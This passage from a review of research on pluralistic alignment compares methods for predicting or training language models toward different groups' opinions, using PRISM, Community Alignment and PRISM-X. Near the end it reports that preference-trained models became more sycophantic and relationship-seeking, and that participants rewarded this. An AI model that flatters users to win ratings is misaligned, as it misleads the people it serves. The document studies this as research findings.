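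The next table shows why by comparing how far each group's average rating was from everyone's with how far the label moved the post-trained judges. Ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two figures would match if the label worked perfectly.

| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: effect of label | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: effect of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
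| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Every label raised the judges' politeness ratings, including the "Asian" label, even though Asian raters found the emails less polite than other people did. The "Asian" label still brought the judges closer to Asian raters, because the unlabelled judges had rated the emails far too low, at 0.38 on average against 0.58 for people. Almost any increase would have brought them closer to almost any group. Based on average ratings alone, the "White" label (an increase of 0.051) would have brought a judge closer to Asian raters than the "Asian" label did (0.029). A researcher who compared only the labelled and unlabelled judges would have seen an improvement for Asian raters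 and could have mistaken it for knowledge of their views.

On offensiveness, the labels carried more information about the groups. Occhipinti and colleagues write that these labels raised post-trained judges' ratings whatever the group, but in their figures ratings fell slightly with the labels for White people and men. The labels for Black and White raters moved ratings in the right direction but too far. The label for women raised ratings by 0.039, although women had rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did. Higher ratings took the judges away from people's real ratings on this task, so the labels that raised ratings most tended to reduce similarity to people's ratings most, with a correlation of −0.93 between the two changes.

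Larger models were better judges overall but did not respond better to labels. That may not hold for models with many more than 70 billion weights. Each text also had only about six human ratings across all the groups, so a group's distribution for one text often comes from only a few people. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their comparisons between groups by matching the number of raters and by counting only the top answer.

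### Predicting a group from a few of its answers

A sample of a group's answers can give a model information that the group's name doesn't. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduces GPO, a method for using such samples. (It is unrelated to GRPO, and to the GDPO of the previous section.) GPO adds a second network to the language model, also a transformer, which learns to predict one group's opinions after training on those of many others.

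1. The language model turns each question, joined to one of its answer options, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers pair each embedding with the share of a group that chose the option.
2. They pick one of the training groups at random. The second network receives the shares for some of that group's questions, while the shares for the rest stay hidden.
3. The network predicts the hidden shares, and training adjusts its weights to make the real ones more probable.
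4. The last two steps repeat with other groups and with different numbers of visible questions.
5. For a new group, the network receives 15 or 20 sample answers and predicts the others. Its weights no longer change.

If x stands for the embeddings and y for the shares, and the first m of n shares are visible, training maximises the average of

log p(yₘ₊₁ | x, y₁ … yₘ) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₘ).

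The network isn't given the order of the samples, so rearranging them doesn't change its predictions. It predicts each hidden answer from the visible ones, without using its predictions for the other hidden answers.

The researchers tested GPO on 22 US groups from OpinionQA and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA, training on 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the groups and testing on the rest. They used the language models Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B, both long out of date. GPO beat the next-best method by 7.1 per cent on the US groups and 8.4 per cent on the countries. The next-best method on the US groups was also trained on many groups, but it fine-tuned the language model itself, which took about 4.7 times as long as GPO.

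They also tried putting the sample answers directly in the prompt. The models then scored much lower than with no prompt at all, perhaps because they had rarely seen text in that format. The newer models in Liu, Kaneko and Chu's experiment handled such samples better, although for Germany the samples helped only when the prompt was in German.

Fine-tuning a separate model on each group's 15 or 20 samples did better than naming the group, but worse than GPO. The training described earlier used around a thousand questions per group, so this isn't a fair test of it. The result suggests that when a developer has only a few of a group's answers, also training on other groups' answers helps.

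GPO probably learns both how people in general answer surveys and how to infer a particular group's leaning from its sample, and these scores can't separate the two. Zhao, Dang and Grover illustrate the second with a question about climate change, where the predictions for six groups differ in roughly the same way as the groups' actual answers. Giving the network a different group's sample and scoring its predictions against the original group's answers would measure how much the sample matters.

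GPO doesn't change the language model's default opinions. In these experiments, the language model only supplies the embeddings, and the researchers score the second network's predictions. A user who asked Alpaca about climate change would get the same answer whichever group's opinions GPO had just predicted. Zhao, Dang and Grover note that a developer could train the language model using the second network as a reward model. That might change the default opinions, but their experiments don't include that step.

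### A correction that does not depend on the group

In *Beyond Sociodemographic Prompting*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) had 15 models predict how groups had answered 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, a poll about science and health. Telling the models to imagine being a member of the group did not consistently improve their predictions.

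The researchers then fitted a regression to correct the share a model predicts for each answer. If a model tends to predict 90 per cent where the true figure is nearer 60, the regression lowers such predictions. The correction raised similarity to the real answers in 94.8 per cent of the combinations of model, survey and method of asking, by an average of 16.3 per cent. Five example questions were often enough to fit the regression.

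Much of that gain came from correcting coarse predictions. In two of the three methods of asking, a model gave five single answers and the researchers counted them, so its predictions could only be multiples of 20 per cent. With no group named, the correction raised the five main models' scores on these two methods from about 64 to 85 out of 100. When the models wrote out percentages instead, the score rose only from 80.1 to 85.1.

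None of this 5-point gain comes from information about a particular group. Kambhatla and colleagues fitted one regression to all the groups together. A prompt that names no group gives the same prediction for all of them, so the corrected prediction is also the same for Democrats as for Republicans. Naming the group in the prompt raised the corrected score by about one point, to 86.2.

In some cases the correction may not have depended on the model either. On the World Values Survey, Claude, Llama and Mistral had scores for high-income people ranging from 66.0 to 77.1 before correction, and all three scored 82.2 after it. The three models' corrected scores also matched one another for middle-income people and for low-income people. The most likely explanation is that the regression had learned to give every option the same share whatever the model predicted. As the example in the second section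 showed, an even split like this can score well on this measure without containing any information about anyone's opinions.

Kambhatla and colleagues expect that fitting a separate regression to each group would help that group more. That seems plausible, but it would need a sample of answers from every group.

### Building a population from descriptions

Many populations have no survey. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to estimate a country's opinion distribution from public statistics about who lives there. For each question, a language model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity to consider in addition to age and gender. The method lists every combination of these characteristics, such as young Catholic women with degrees, and another model call removes the implausible ones. A model then invents a typical member of each remaining group and writes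 several viewpoints that people in the group might hold. A model answers the question from each viewpoint, and the method averages the answers within each group and then across groups.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 28,763 country-question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA, using four models to give the answers. Their main baseline, Modular Pluralism, averages the answers of several models, each fine-tuned on texts from a different community. On the full collection and a subset about health, the new method's Jensen-Shannon distance from the real answers was 8.4 to 26.4 per cent lower than the baseline's.

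A second test, on 1,191 questions, included models fine-tuned on survey answers to other questions, with a method Cao and colleagues published in 2025. Lower distances are better.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country named in prompt | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
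| Demographic Pluralism | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

The new method beat fine-tuning on three of the four models, but the best result in the table came from fine-tuning. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 was further from the real answers than the same model with only a country in its prompt, so something probably went wrong in its training. The table therefore doesn't show that survey answers are worth less than descriptions. The new method's advantage over Modular Pluralism shrank to between 4 and 14 per cent in this test, because Modular Pluralism did better than on the full collection.

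Averaging many viewpoints also spreads the answers out, which can reduce the distance by itself. Two results fit this explanation. On GlobalOpinionQA, writing only one viewpoint per group hurt performance more than removing the group descriptions. Counting every group equally also worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population, whereas a method that reconstructs the population would be expected to do better with population weights. Wu and colleagues found that predictions were worse for the larger groups, so weighting by size gave more influence to the worst predictions.

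Removing the descriptions while keeping several viewpoints also made the predictions worse in nearly every case, so spreading the answers can't be the whole explanation. Where survey records allowed it, the researchers also compared predictions with the real answers of specific groups. With Qwen2.5, using several viewpoints instead of one reduced the distance between predicted and real answers for these groups by 29.9 per cent, almost as much as for whole countries.

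### Prompted answers and default answers

As the third section explained, a model can predict how the town's residents will answer without sharing their views, so a test prompt that mentions the town can't show whether training changed the model's default opinions. A good score might not come from the training either, since the model may have predicted the answers just as well before. The developer can check this by running the same prompt on the untrained model.

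A prompt could still replace training in a finished product. Developers can leave the weights unchanged and place a standing instruction before every conversation, and users would then get the town's answers without mentioning the town. But a short description has so far been a weak and unreliable instruction. In the experiment with 13 groups of Americans, a persona prompt gave a much smaller own-group advantage than DPO did, although that prompt only described the user.

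A test that leaves out the town's name can still contain clues about who is asking, such as the language of the questions. In Liu, Kaneko and Chu's experiment, asking in Chinese changed the answers about as much as naming China did. If some residents write to the chatbot in Spanish, the developer has to measure its default opinions in Spanish as well as in English.

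## What do people's ratings of chatbot answers record about their group's views?

Ratings of chatbot replies record a group's opinions less directly than survey answers do (see the first section). How much the ratings record depends partly on what people discuss and which replies they see.

Bhatia and colleagues took their questions from PRISM, which links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. The participants were English speakers born in 75 countries, all recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies.

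PRISM's profile of each rater includes age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and country, but not political party or opinions on issues such as abortion. PRISM can supply ratings from Christians or from older people, but a researcher would need a separate survey to find out what those groups think about such issues.

The researchers tried to recruit samples that matched each country's census on age, gender and ethnicity. They ended up with 386 people in Britain and 341 in the United States, and later picked out 243 and 230 of them who matched the census better. Even then, some groups were off by up to about 7 percentage points, and the researchers did not match the samples on education, income or politics.

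### From a survey to a training example

Suppose a retired nurse in Leeds takes part. She begins with a survey, in which she writes a short "constitution" describing how an AI model should behave. She might ask for accurate, polite answers that don't take sides. She also describes her own values and uses sliders to rate how important it is to her that a model is factual, safe, creative and so on.

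She then has six conversations. In two she can talk about anything, in two she picks something that matters to her or reflects her values, and in two she picks something that people in her community or country would disagree about. Kirk and colleagues call these unguided, values-guided and controversy-guided conversations.

In a controversy-guided conversation, a participant types "Should assisted dying be legal?" Four randomly chosen, unnamed models reply. She rates each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software records a score from 1 to 100 that she doesn't see.

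| Reply (invented) | Score |
|---|---|
| Lists arguments on both sides | 82 |
| Gives both sides in one paragraph | 64 |
| Gives both sides and suggests talking to a doctor | 61 |
| Declines to discuss the subject | 15 |

The conversation continues with the model she scored highest, which now gives her two replies to rate at each turn. At the end, she rates that model's first reply on several qualities, says how much each quality influenced her choice, and comments on the whole conversation.

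A developer can turn her four opening scores into six pairs for DPO, with the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the chosen one. Kirk and colleagues suggest counting scores within 5 to 10 points of each other as a tie, which removes the pair scored 64 and 61 and leaves five. Each training example contains her question, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. Standard DPO does not use her constitution, her age or the size of the gap between the scores.

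None of the five pairs shows whether she supports assisted dying. Three replies took no side and the other declined to answer, so a supporter and an opponent could have given the same scores. Training on these pairs would mostly teach a model to use lists and not to refuse.

Some of the real data has the same problem. One participant asked whether a trans woman should be allowed to compete professionally against other women. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude gave the same reply, saying that there were reasonable arguments on several sides. The participant scored the two replies 5 and 6. They clearly disliked the reply, but we can't tell from the scores which answer they wanted.

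### When people rate the same reply differently

In 40 cases, two or more people typed the same prompt and received the same reply. Their highest and lowest scores differed by 35.4 points on average. In 44 cases, one person received identical replies from different models and scored them only 5.8 points apart on average. The 5.8-point gap probably understates how inconsistent each person's ratings are, because people usually saw the identical replies side by side.

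People therefore disagree in their ratings much more than random slider movements would explain. But many of the 40 cases were greetings. Eight people said hello and got the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their average scores for it ranged from 21 to 100. The reply has no political content, so some people probably use the slider more generously than others or expect more from a greeting.

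Three other people asked whether God exists, got the one-word answer "yes", and scored it 71, 17 and 17. The low scores could have come from atheists, or from believers who wanted a longer answer.

### What people say they want and what they reward

Kirk and colleagues compared what people said in the survey that they wanted with how they explained their choices after each conversation. The importance a person gave to a quality in the survey correlated only weakly with how well they thought their favourite model did on it, or with how much it had influenced their choice.

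The researchers suggest several reasons why people's ratings may differ from their stated preferences. People may find it hard to describe their preferences in the abstract, or may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Someone may care about safety but never discuss anything dangerous, or find none of the replies safe. A participant who values caution may also enjoy arguing with a more provocative model for a few minutes, especially since the top-scoring model continues the conversation.

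These questions were about the qualities of a chatbot, so the weak correlation doesn't show that political opinions have no effect on ratings. It does suggest that training on what a group says it wants could produce a different model from training on the answers it rates highly.

Many people also want a chatbot that doesn't share their opinions. On average, participants rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 out of 100, though their ratings varied widely, and rated qualities such as factuality and helpfulness at 86 to 89. Some asked for no political bias, and a few wanted a model that would challenge their views. If the nurse strongly opposes assisted dying but wants a neutral chatbot, her ratings will favour neutral replies, and training on them would move a model toward neutrality and away from her opinion.

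### Different groups ask different questions

Kirk and colleagues used clustering software to sort the opening prompts into 22 topics, leaving about 30 per cent unsorted. Although they had encouraged people to discuss controversies, the abortion cluster contained only 158 conversations, about 2 per cent of the total. The cluster on gender and LGBTQ+ identity contained 286, and the one on Israel and Palestine 320. By contrast, every pair in Zhao and colleagues' survey-based data set one answer against another.

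Topics also varied between groups. Women and non-binary people raised gender issues more often than men, older people talked more about elections, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from almost every other region. The researchers tested links between demographic groups and topics, and found that 11 per cent were statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, far more than chance would produce. But demographics and the type of conversation together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in topics on average.

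This makes PRISM hard to use for the matched comparison described in the first section. If one model trains on older people's ratings and another on younger people's, their training data will differ in prompts and replies as well as in preferences.

### Which models people prefer

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by turning the scores into contests between pairs of models. Their method starts at one model, repeatedly picks a challenger at random, and moves to the challenger with a probability equal to the share of contests the challenger won against the current model. A model's final score is the share of time the method spends on it in the long run.

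The models' ranking depended on the subject. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. The ranking also depended on who rated the answers. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa.

These differences could reflect opinions, but the groups also discussed different topics. The researchers gave each type of conversation equal weight, which only partly corrects for this. Scores from random samples of 100 people were also noisy, and the top ten models had similar scores, so a model can move several places in a small group's ranking by chance.

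The researchers then ran a regression on 30,049 opening replies to test whether a reply's style could explain its score. The table shows the change in score associated with each feature when the others stay the same.

| Feature of the reply | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|
| 100 more characters | +2.7 |
| Numbered or bulleted list | +7.2 |
| Ends with a question | +2.6 |
| Contains line breaks | −10.8 |
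| Disclaimer such as "As an AI, I don't have opinions" | −2.3 |
| Names the model or its developer | −3.6 |
| Refusal | −9.0 |

Together, these features explained about 6 per cent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.056). The other 94 per cent includes accuracy, relevance, how people use the rating slider and chance, as well as people's opinions. Style might matter more in other datasets, because Kirk and colleagues limited the length of replies and told the models to write around 50 words (the average was 89).

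They also report that when at least one model refused, participants chose a reply that wasn't a refusal 73 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with one refusal among four replies, a random choice would avoid it 75 per cent of the time. The regression is better evidence that people dislike refusals.

### Who chooses the model, and who has to use it

Kirk and colleagues wanted to know what happens when one group of people gives the feedback and others have to use the resulting model. They write that they would ideally have trained models on different groups' ratings. As a less expensive alternative, they let different groups choose among the 21 existing models.

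For the United States, the experiment worked as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of people to make the choice. Some samples had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole census-matched sample, while others had 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.
2. Find the model with the highest average rating in that sample.
3. Measure how much other people like that model, using everyone's ratings and then those of people who are not men, not white, or under 45.
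4. Repeat with new samples to get the range of likely results.

Small samples of people were more likely to pick a model that the wider population rated lower. Samples of men generally picked models that the American population rated lower than those picked by mixed samples of the same size. Samples of white people seemed to pick models that the population as a whole rated slightly higher, but that people who were not white rated lower. A higher average rating can therefore hide lower ratings from a minority.

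The researchers also measured how often people gave a model the top rating when it was among the replies to their opening prompt. The best model for Americans got the top rating 45 per cent of the time. This is well above the 25 per cent expected by chance with four replies, but people still preferred another model's reply most of the time. The figure would be the same or lower if people could choose from all 21 models at once.

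Kirk and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one model to satisfy everyone. That is probably right, but the 45 per cent doesn't prove that people have different tastes, because even people with identical tastes would choose different models if each model answered some questions well and others badly. The experiment shows that it matters who gives the ratings, but the researchers didn't train any models or measure the models' opinions.

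### Nobody can choose a reply they never see

Even a group with strong, consistent opinions can't express them by rating replies that all take a similar position. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, people's choices can't show who wanted a religious one.

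Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, tested how often this happens. They commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each. Three replies were hand-picked, two at opposite ends of a scale of values and one balanced. The fourth was a default reply from Llama 3.3 70B.

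The analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the middle but spread widely in all directions. The 21 language models the researchers tested almost always leaned toward secular and self-expression values when answering in English.

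The researchers counted the models as matching only 41 per cent of people's preferences. For this figure, they took the lowest score that the models reached on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59 per cent therefore include people who prefer balanced replies. The main analysis also excluded every case in which someone chose the default Llama reply, which may make people look less like the models than they are.

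More direct evidence comes from the candidate replies themselves. The researchers sampled four replies independently from one model at a time. Averaged across models, only 15 per cent of these sets included a traditional reply, and only 30 per cent included one with survival values. Making the sampling more random did not reliably increase these shares.

### Asking for replies that differ

To address this, they have one model write all four replies together and tell it to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival reply from 30 to 53 per cent.

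They then tested whether this made preferences easier to learn, using the opening prompts from PRISM and three sets of candidate replies: PRISM's originals from 21 models, independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, and replies that Llama wrote together under the new instruction. In place of human raters, GPT-4o always chose the reply it judged closest to a given value, such as traditional values. They trained two Llama models on these choices with SFT, DPO and GRPO, and GPT-4o judged whether each trained model expressed the value more strongly than the original.

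Models trained on independently sampled replies beat the originals only about half the time, as would be expected if they had learned nothing about the value. This was true even with PRISM's replies, which came from 21 different models. Models trained on replies that were written together won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Bhatia and colleagues also got larger shifts from DPO when the two replies took opposite sides.

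GPT-4o was both the rater and the judge, so the models may partly have learned its particular idea of traditional values. It also rated replies on that value alone, while a real person who cares about tradition but also about clarity and accuracy would give a weaker signal. The failure with PRISM's original replies is therefore more informative than the success with the new ones. If ratings based on a single value can't teach it through the original replies, ordinary people's ratings probably can't either.

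In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) likewise say that training in general can't recover options that nobody offered to the raters. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's models had already been tuned toward particular values, which limited the preferences people could show.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used their method to collect the Community Alignment dataset from people in the same five countries. For each opening prompt, people chose among three replies written together and one default Llama reply.

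| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People rating each prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

People also explained their choice in 44 per cent of the comparisons. These comments could help a researcher tell whether someone liked a reply's position or its layout.

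The shared prompts could be even more useful for measuring an own-group advantage. When members of two groups have rated the same replies to the same prompt, a researcher can train one model on each group's choices and keep everything else the same. This is rarely possible with PRISM, because participants wrote their own prompts. But ten people are too few to show what most of a group prefers on any one prompt, particularly if they belong to several groups.

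The new method doesn't guarantee that the replies cover the opinions a developer cares about. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 40 per cent of the sets had no traditional reply. Four replies with different values may also still agree about a policy. To learn from ratings what a town thinks of a new tax, a developer would have to show residents at least one reply that supports the tax and one that opposes it, and make the two similar in length, style and quality.

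## Does training on one group's ratings move a model's opinions?

Training on different groups' ratings can make models behave somewhat differently, but there is little evidence that it moves a model's answers to opinion surveys closer to the raters' own. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, found the clearest differences in behaviour. They trained copies of seven models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants.

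### Replies to questions about gender

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender, some of which were insulting questions about women. The replies came from a model with 7 billion parameters and no safety filtering. For some replies, the researchers told the model to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. The replies therefore probably differed more in their values than PRISM's did.

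Participants used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed that each reply was toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful. This produced 5,475 ratings of each quality, or 27,375 in all.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did. This figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, so the difference in probability is smaller. If a woman had a 50 per cent chance of calling a reply toxic, a similar man would have a chance of about 45 per cent. By the same calculation, if a White participant had a 50 per cent chance of calling a reply emotionally aware, a Black participant would have a 59 per cent chance, and if a liberal had a 50 per cent chance, a conservative would have a 56 per cent chance.

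The researchers then used DPO to train one copy of each model on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They used toxicity ratings to compare women with men, and emotional awareness ratings for the other two comparisons, because the groups had differed on those qualities. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. The table shows the average differences across the seven starting models.

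| Ratings used in training | Quality scored | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's, compared with men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals', compared with conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants', compared with Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Training on all participants' ratings lowered toxicity by 0.24 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. The choice of group mattered relatively more for emotional awareness, which rose by only 0.08 when the models trained on all participants' ratings of it.

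Changes in method often mattered more than the choice of group. When the researchers replaced individual toxicity ratings with a majority vote on each reply, toxicity fell by 0.16 instead of 0.24. When they trained on ratings of both qualities together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.16 and GRPO by 0.02. A developer who changed the raters and the training method at the same time could easily mistake an effect of the method for an effect of the raters.

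These effects may also be larger than in an ordinary chatbot. All seven starting models were "uncensored" versions, altered to refuse less. An ordinary chatbot rarely insults anyone, so training has less toxicity to remove.

### Did the differences carry over?

Ali and colleagues also tested each pair of models on the quality it was not trained on. The model trained on women's toxicity ratings and the one trained on men's did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.86). The pair trained on political groups' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity (p = 0.50), and neither did the pair trained on ethnic groups' ratings (p = 0.88).

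Training on ratings of one quality also changed the other. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.07, almost as much as training on ratings of emotional awareness did. Training on ratings of emotional awareness lowered toxicity by about 0.15. A before-and-after comparison would have shown these effects clearly, but they didn't detectably depend on whose ratings the models had learned from.

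Toxicity and emotional awareness are behaviours, not survey opinions. A model can be polite or rude whether it supports or opposes a ban on abortion. The researchers did not ask their models any survey questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether women's ratings moved a model toward women's opinions. There is some reason to doubt that they did, because if the difference between groups did not carry over from toxicity to emotional awareness, it seems unlikely to carry over to a question about immigration.

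### Whose idea of emotional awareness?

The experiment can't show that each model moved toward its own group, even in behaviour, because no group judged the results. The own-group advantage compares both models with the group's own answers, but here GPT-4o-mini supplied the standard. Two human experts scored 50 of the same replies, and average agreement was 85 per cent, but this doesn't show that conservatives or Black participants would have agreed.

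Suppose conservatives value practical advice in an upsetting situation, while liberals prefer a reply that names the user's feelings. A model trained on conservatives' ratings might give more practical advice, which conservatives would consider more emotionally aware. If GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness by the liberals' standard, it would give that model a lower score than the one trained on liberals' ratings. The result would look like the one in the table, even though each model had moved toward the group whose ratings it was trained on.

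Black participants rated more replies as emotionally aware than White participants did, and the models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower. More generous ratings could explain the lower scores only if they changed the order of the replies or created ties, because DPO uses only the order. Adding a point to every rating, for example, would change nothing. The groups may instead have liked different replies.

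The two groups had also seen mostly different replies, at least in the comparison by ethnicity. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness across a set of 1,761 replies, and the researchers used an equal number from White participants. Most replies rated by one group would therefore be missing from the other group's data. Averaging over the seven starting models can't remove this kind of chance difference, because they all learned from the same ratings.

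The researchers could test for an own-group advantage by asking new conservative and liberal participants to rate both models' replies without knowing which model wrote which. If each group preferred the model trained on its own side's ratings, each model would have learned something about its group's taste.

### Four countries' ratings and their survey opinions

A small student project at Stanford tested survey opinions directly. It has not been peer reviewed, and an online forum automatically rejected a write-up of it under a rule against text that relies heavily on a language model. Its results deserve little weight on their own, but its design is close to what the question requires.

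The students wanted to know whether a model could pick up a country's opinions from ratings of neutral conversations. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion weights, on PRISM ratings from the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. Each copy was trained with DPO on about 600 pairs of replies. The students used only PRISM's unguided conversations and left out those about values or controversies.

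They then compared the models' answers to GlobalOpinionQA questions with those of people in the four countries. For each model, they subtracted its average similarity to the other three countries from its similarity to its own country. The difference was +0.022 for the United States, +0.021 for Britain, −0.016 for Mexico and −0.033 for Chile. Every confidence interval included zero.

The students call this the own-country advantage, but it is the comparison warned against in the first section because it measures which country one model is closest to. All four models were closer to American and British opinion (about 0.74) than to Chilean or Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72). If the starting model already leaned this way, the American and British figures would be positive and the other two negative even without any effect from training.

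Comparing two models on the same country's answers avoids this problem. The model trained on British ratings was slightly closer to Chilean opinion, by 0.0024, than the model trained on Chilean ratings. The Chilean model was closer than the Mexican model to both Chilean and Mexican opinion. Neither result suggests that training on a country's ratings moved a model closer to that country's opinions, although one training run per country can't separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of the random seed.

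The students suggest that neutral conversations contain too little information about a country's opinions, or that what the model learned in pretraining outweighed that information. The first explanation seems more likely, because you can tell almost nothing about what a person thinks of NATO from which cake recipe they prefer. Even the models' writing styles barely differed. A classifier using 22 features of style, such as word count and punctuation, told the American model's texts from the British model's only 53 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50.

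The students also point to uneven training quality and to having fewer survey questions with answers from Chile and Mexico. They mention smaller training samples for those two countries too, which seems to conflict with their statement that they balanced the data.

The model's small size could also have hidden an effect. Liu and colleagues found that much larger base models nearly always chose the first option, and a very small model may likewise respond more to the order of the options than to their content. The null result therefore doesn't rule out an effect in a larger model, with more ratings, with conversations about disputed subjects, or for groups that disagree more sharply, such as political parties.

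### Asking the same people two years later

Several of the researchers who collected PRISM returned to its participants to find out whether they liked models trained on their ratings. For Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, 530 people from 52 countries came back about two years after giving their original ratings. Each compared four models without knowing which was which:

1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained
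2. The same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings (the pooled model)
3. The same model after training that also learned a separate code for each person (the individual model)
4. A Llama model with 8 or 70 billion weights and a prompt describing the participant

The code in the individual model is a list of numbers that takes up as much room as ten tokens, and the software puts it in front of the person's question. Everyone's code is a mixture of the same shared components, in proportions that training adjusts to fit that person's ratings. If L is the DPO loss on a pair of replies, training minimises the average of

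α × L(with the person's code) + (1 − α) × L(with a general code),

where α sets how much weight goes to the individual. The general code is for users whose ratings the model has never seen.

Participants had four conversations, three of the same kinds as in PRISM and a fourth about their emotional wellbeing. In each, they typed an opening message, saw a reply from each of the four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

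| Model | Favourite first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Original Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompt describing the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

The ratings are on a scale from 0 to 100. Both trained models clearly beat the original, including in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a subject PRISM had not asked people to discuss. Participants' preferences had changed little. When they saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, 92 per cent agreed it still described what they wanted.

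The gap between the individual and pooled models was small. The difference in first choices was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. When participants ranked the models after talking to them, the difference was not significant, but their ratings differed significantly, by 1.5 points. Most of the gain over the original Llama therefore came from training on people's ratings in general.

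Even the small gap may not come from each person's own ratings, because the individual model had a different training procedure from the pooled one as well as personal codes. The researchers could have separated these effects by giving each participant a fifth model, the individual model with another participant's code. If people liked it as much as the version with their own code, the codes would have contained no useful information about them as individuals.

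Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences about chatbots. They also point out that the pooled model can adapt to people indirectly, because people who ask about the same subject may like similar replies. Another reason could be a lack of data, since each person had only a few conversations in PRISM.

The experiment has no models trained on a single group, such as women or British participants. A model trained on a group's ratings might do better than one trained on an individual's because it would have many more ratings to learn from. But it might do no better than the pooled model if the group's members disagree with one another as much as with everyone else.

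### Longer, warmer and slightly less opinionated

Part of the trained models' success came from writing longer replies. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original Llama and 262 for the models with a descriptive prompt. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would pick a reply.

By a rough calculation, the pooled model's extra 49 characters would multiply its odds of winning by 1.57 to the power of 0.49, or about 1.25. Its actual odds against the original Llama were 1.31. For the models with a descriptive prompt, which wrote 44 fewer characters, the same calculation predicts odds of 0.82, and the actual odds were 0.80. These models may have lost mainly because they wrote less, not because the descriptions were misleading.

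When Kirk and colleagues adjusted their results for length, the pooled model's advantage shrank sharply. The individual model kept a significant advantage over the original, although its replies were about as long as the pooled model's. But longer replies may also have other qualities, such as useful detail, so adjusting for length can remove some of what people liked.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 score every model's replies from 1 to 10 on four traits. The table compares the two trained models with the other two. Its last column shows how much higher participants rated a conversation for each extra point on a trait, with length and the other traits held constant.

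| Trait | Change with training | Rating points per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No significant effect |

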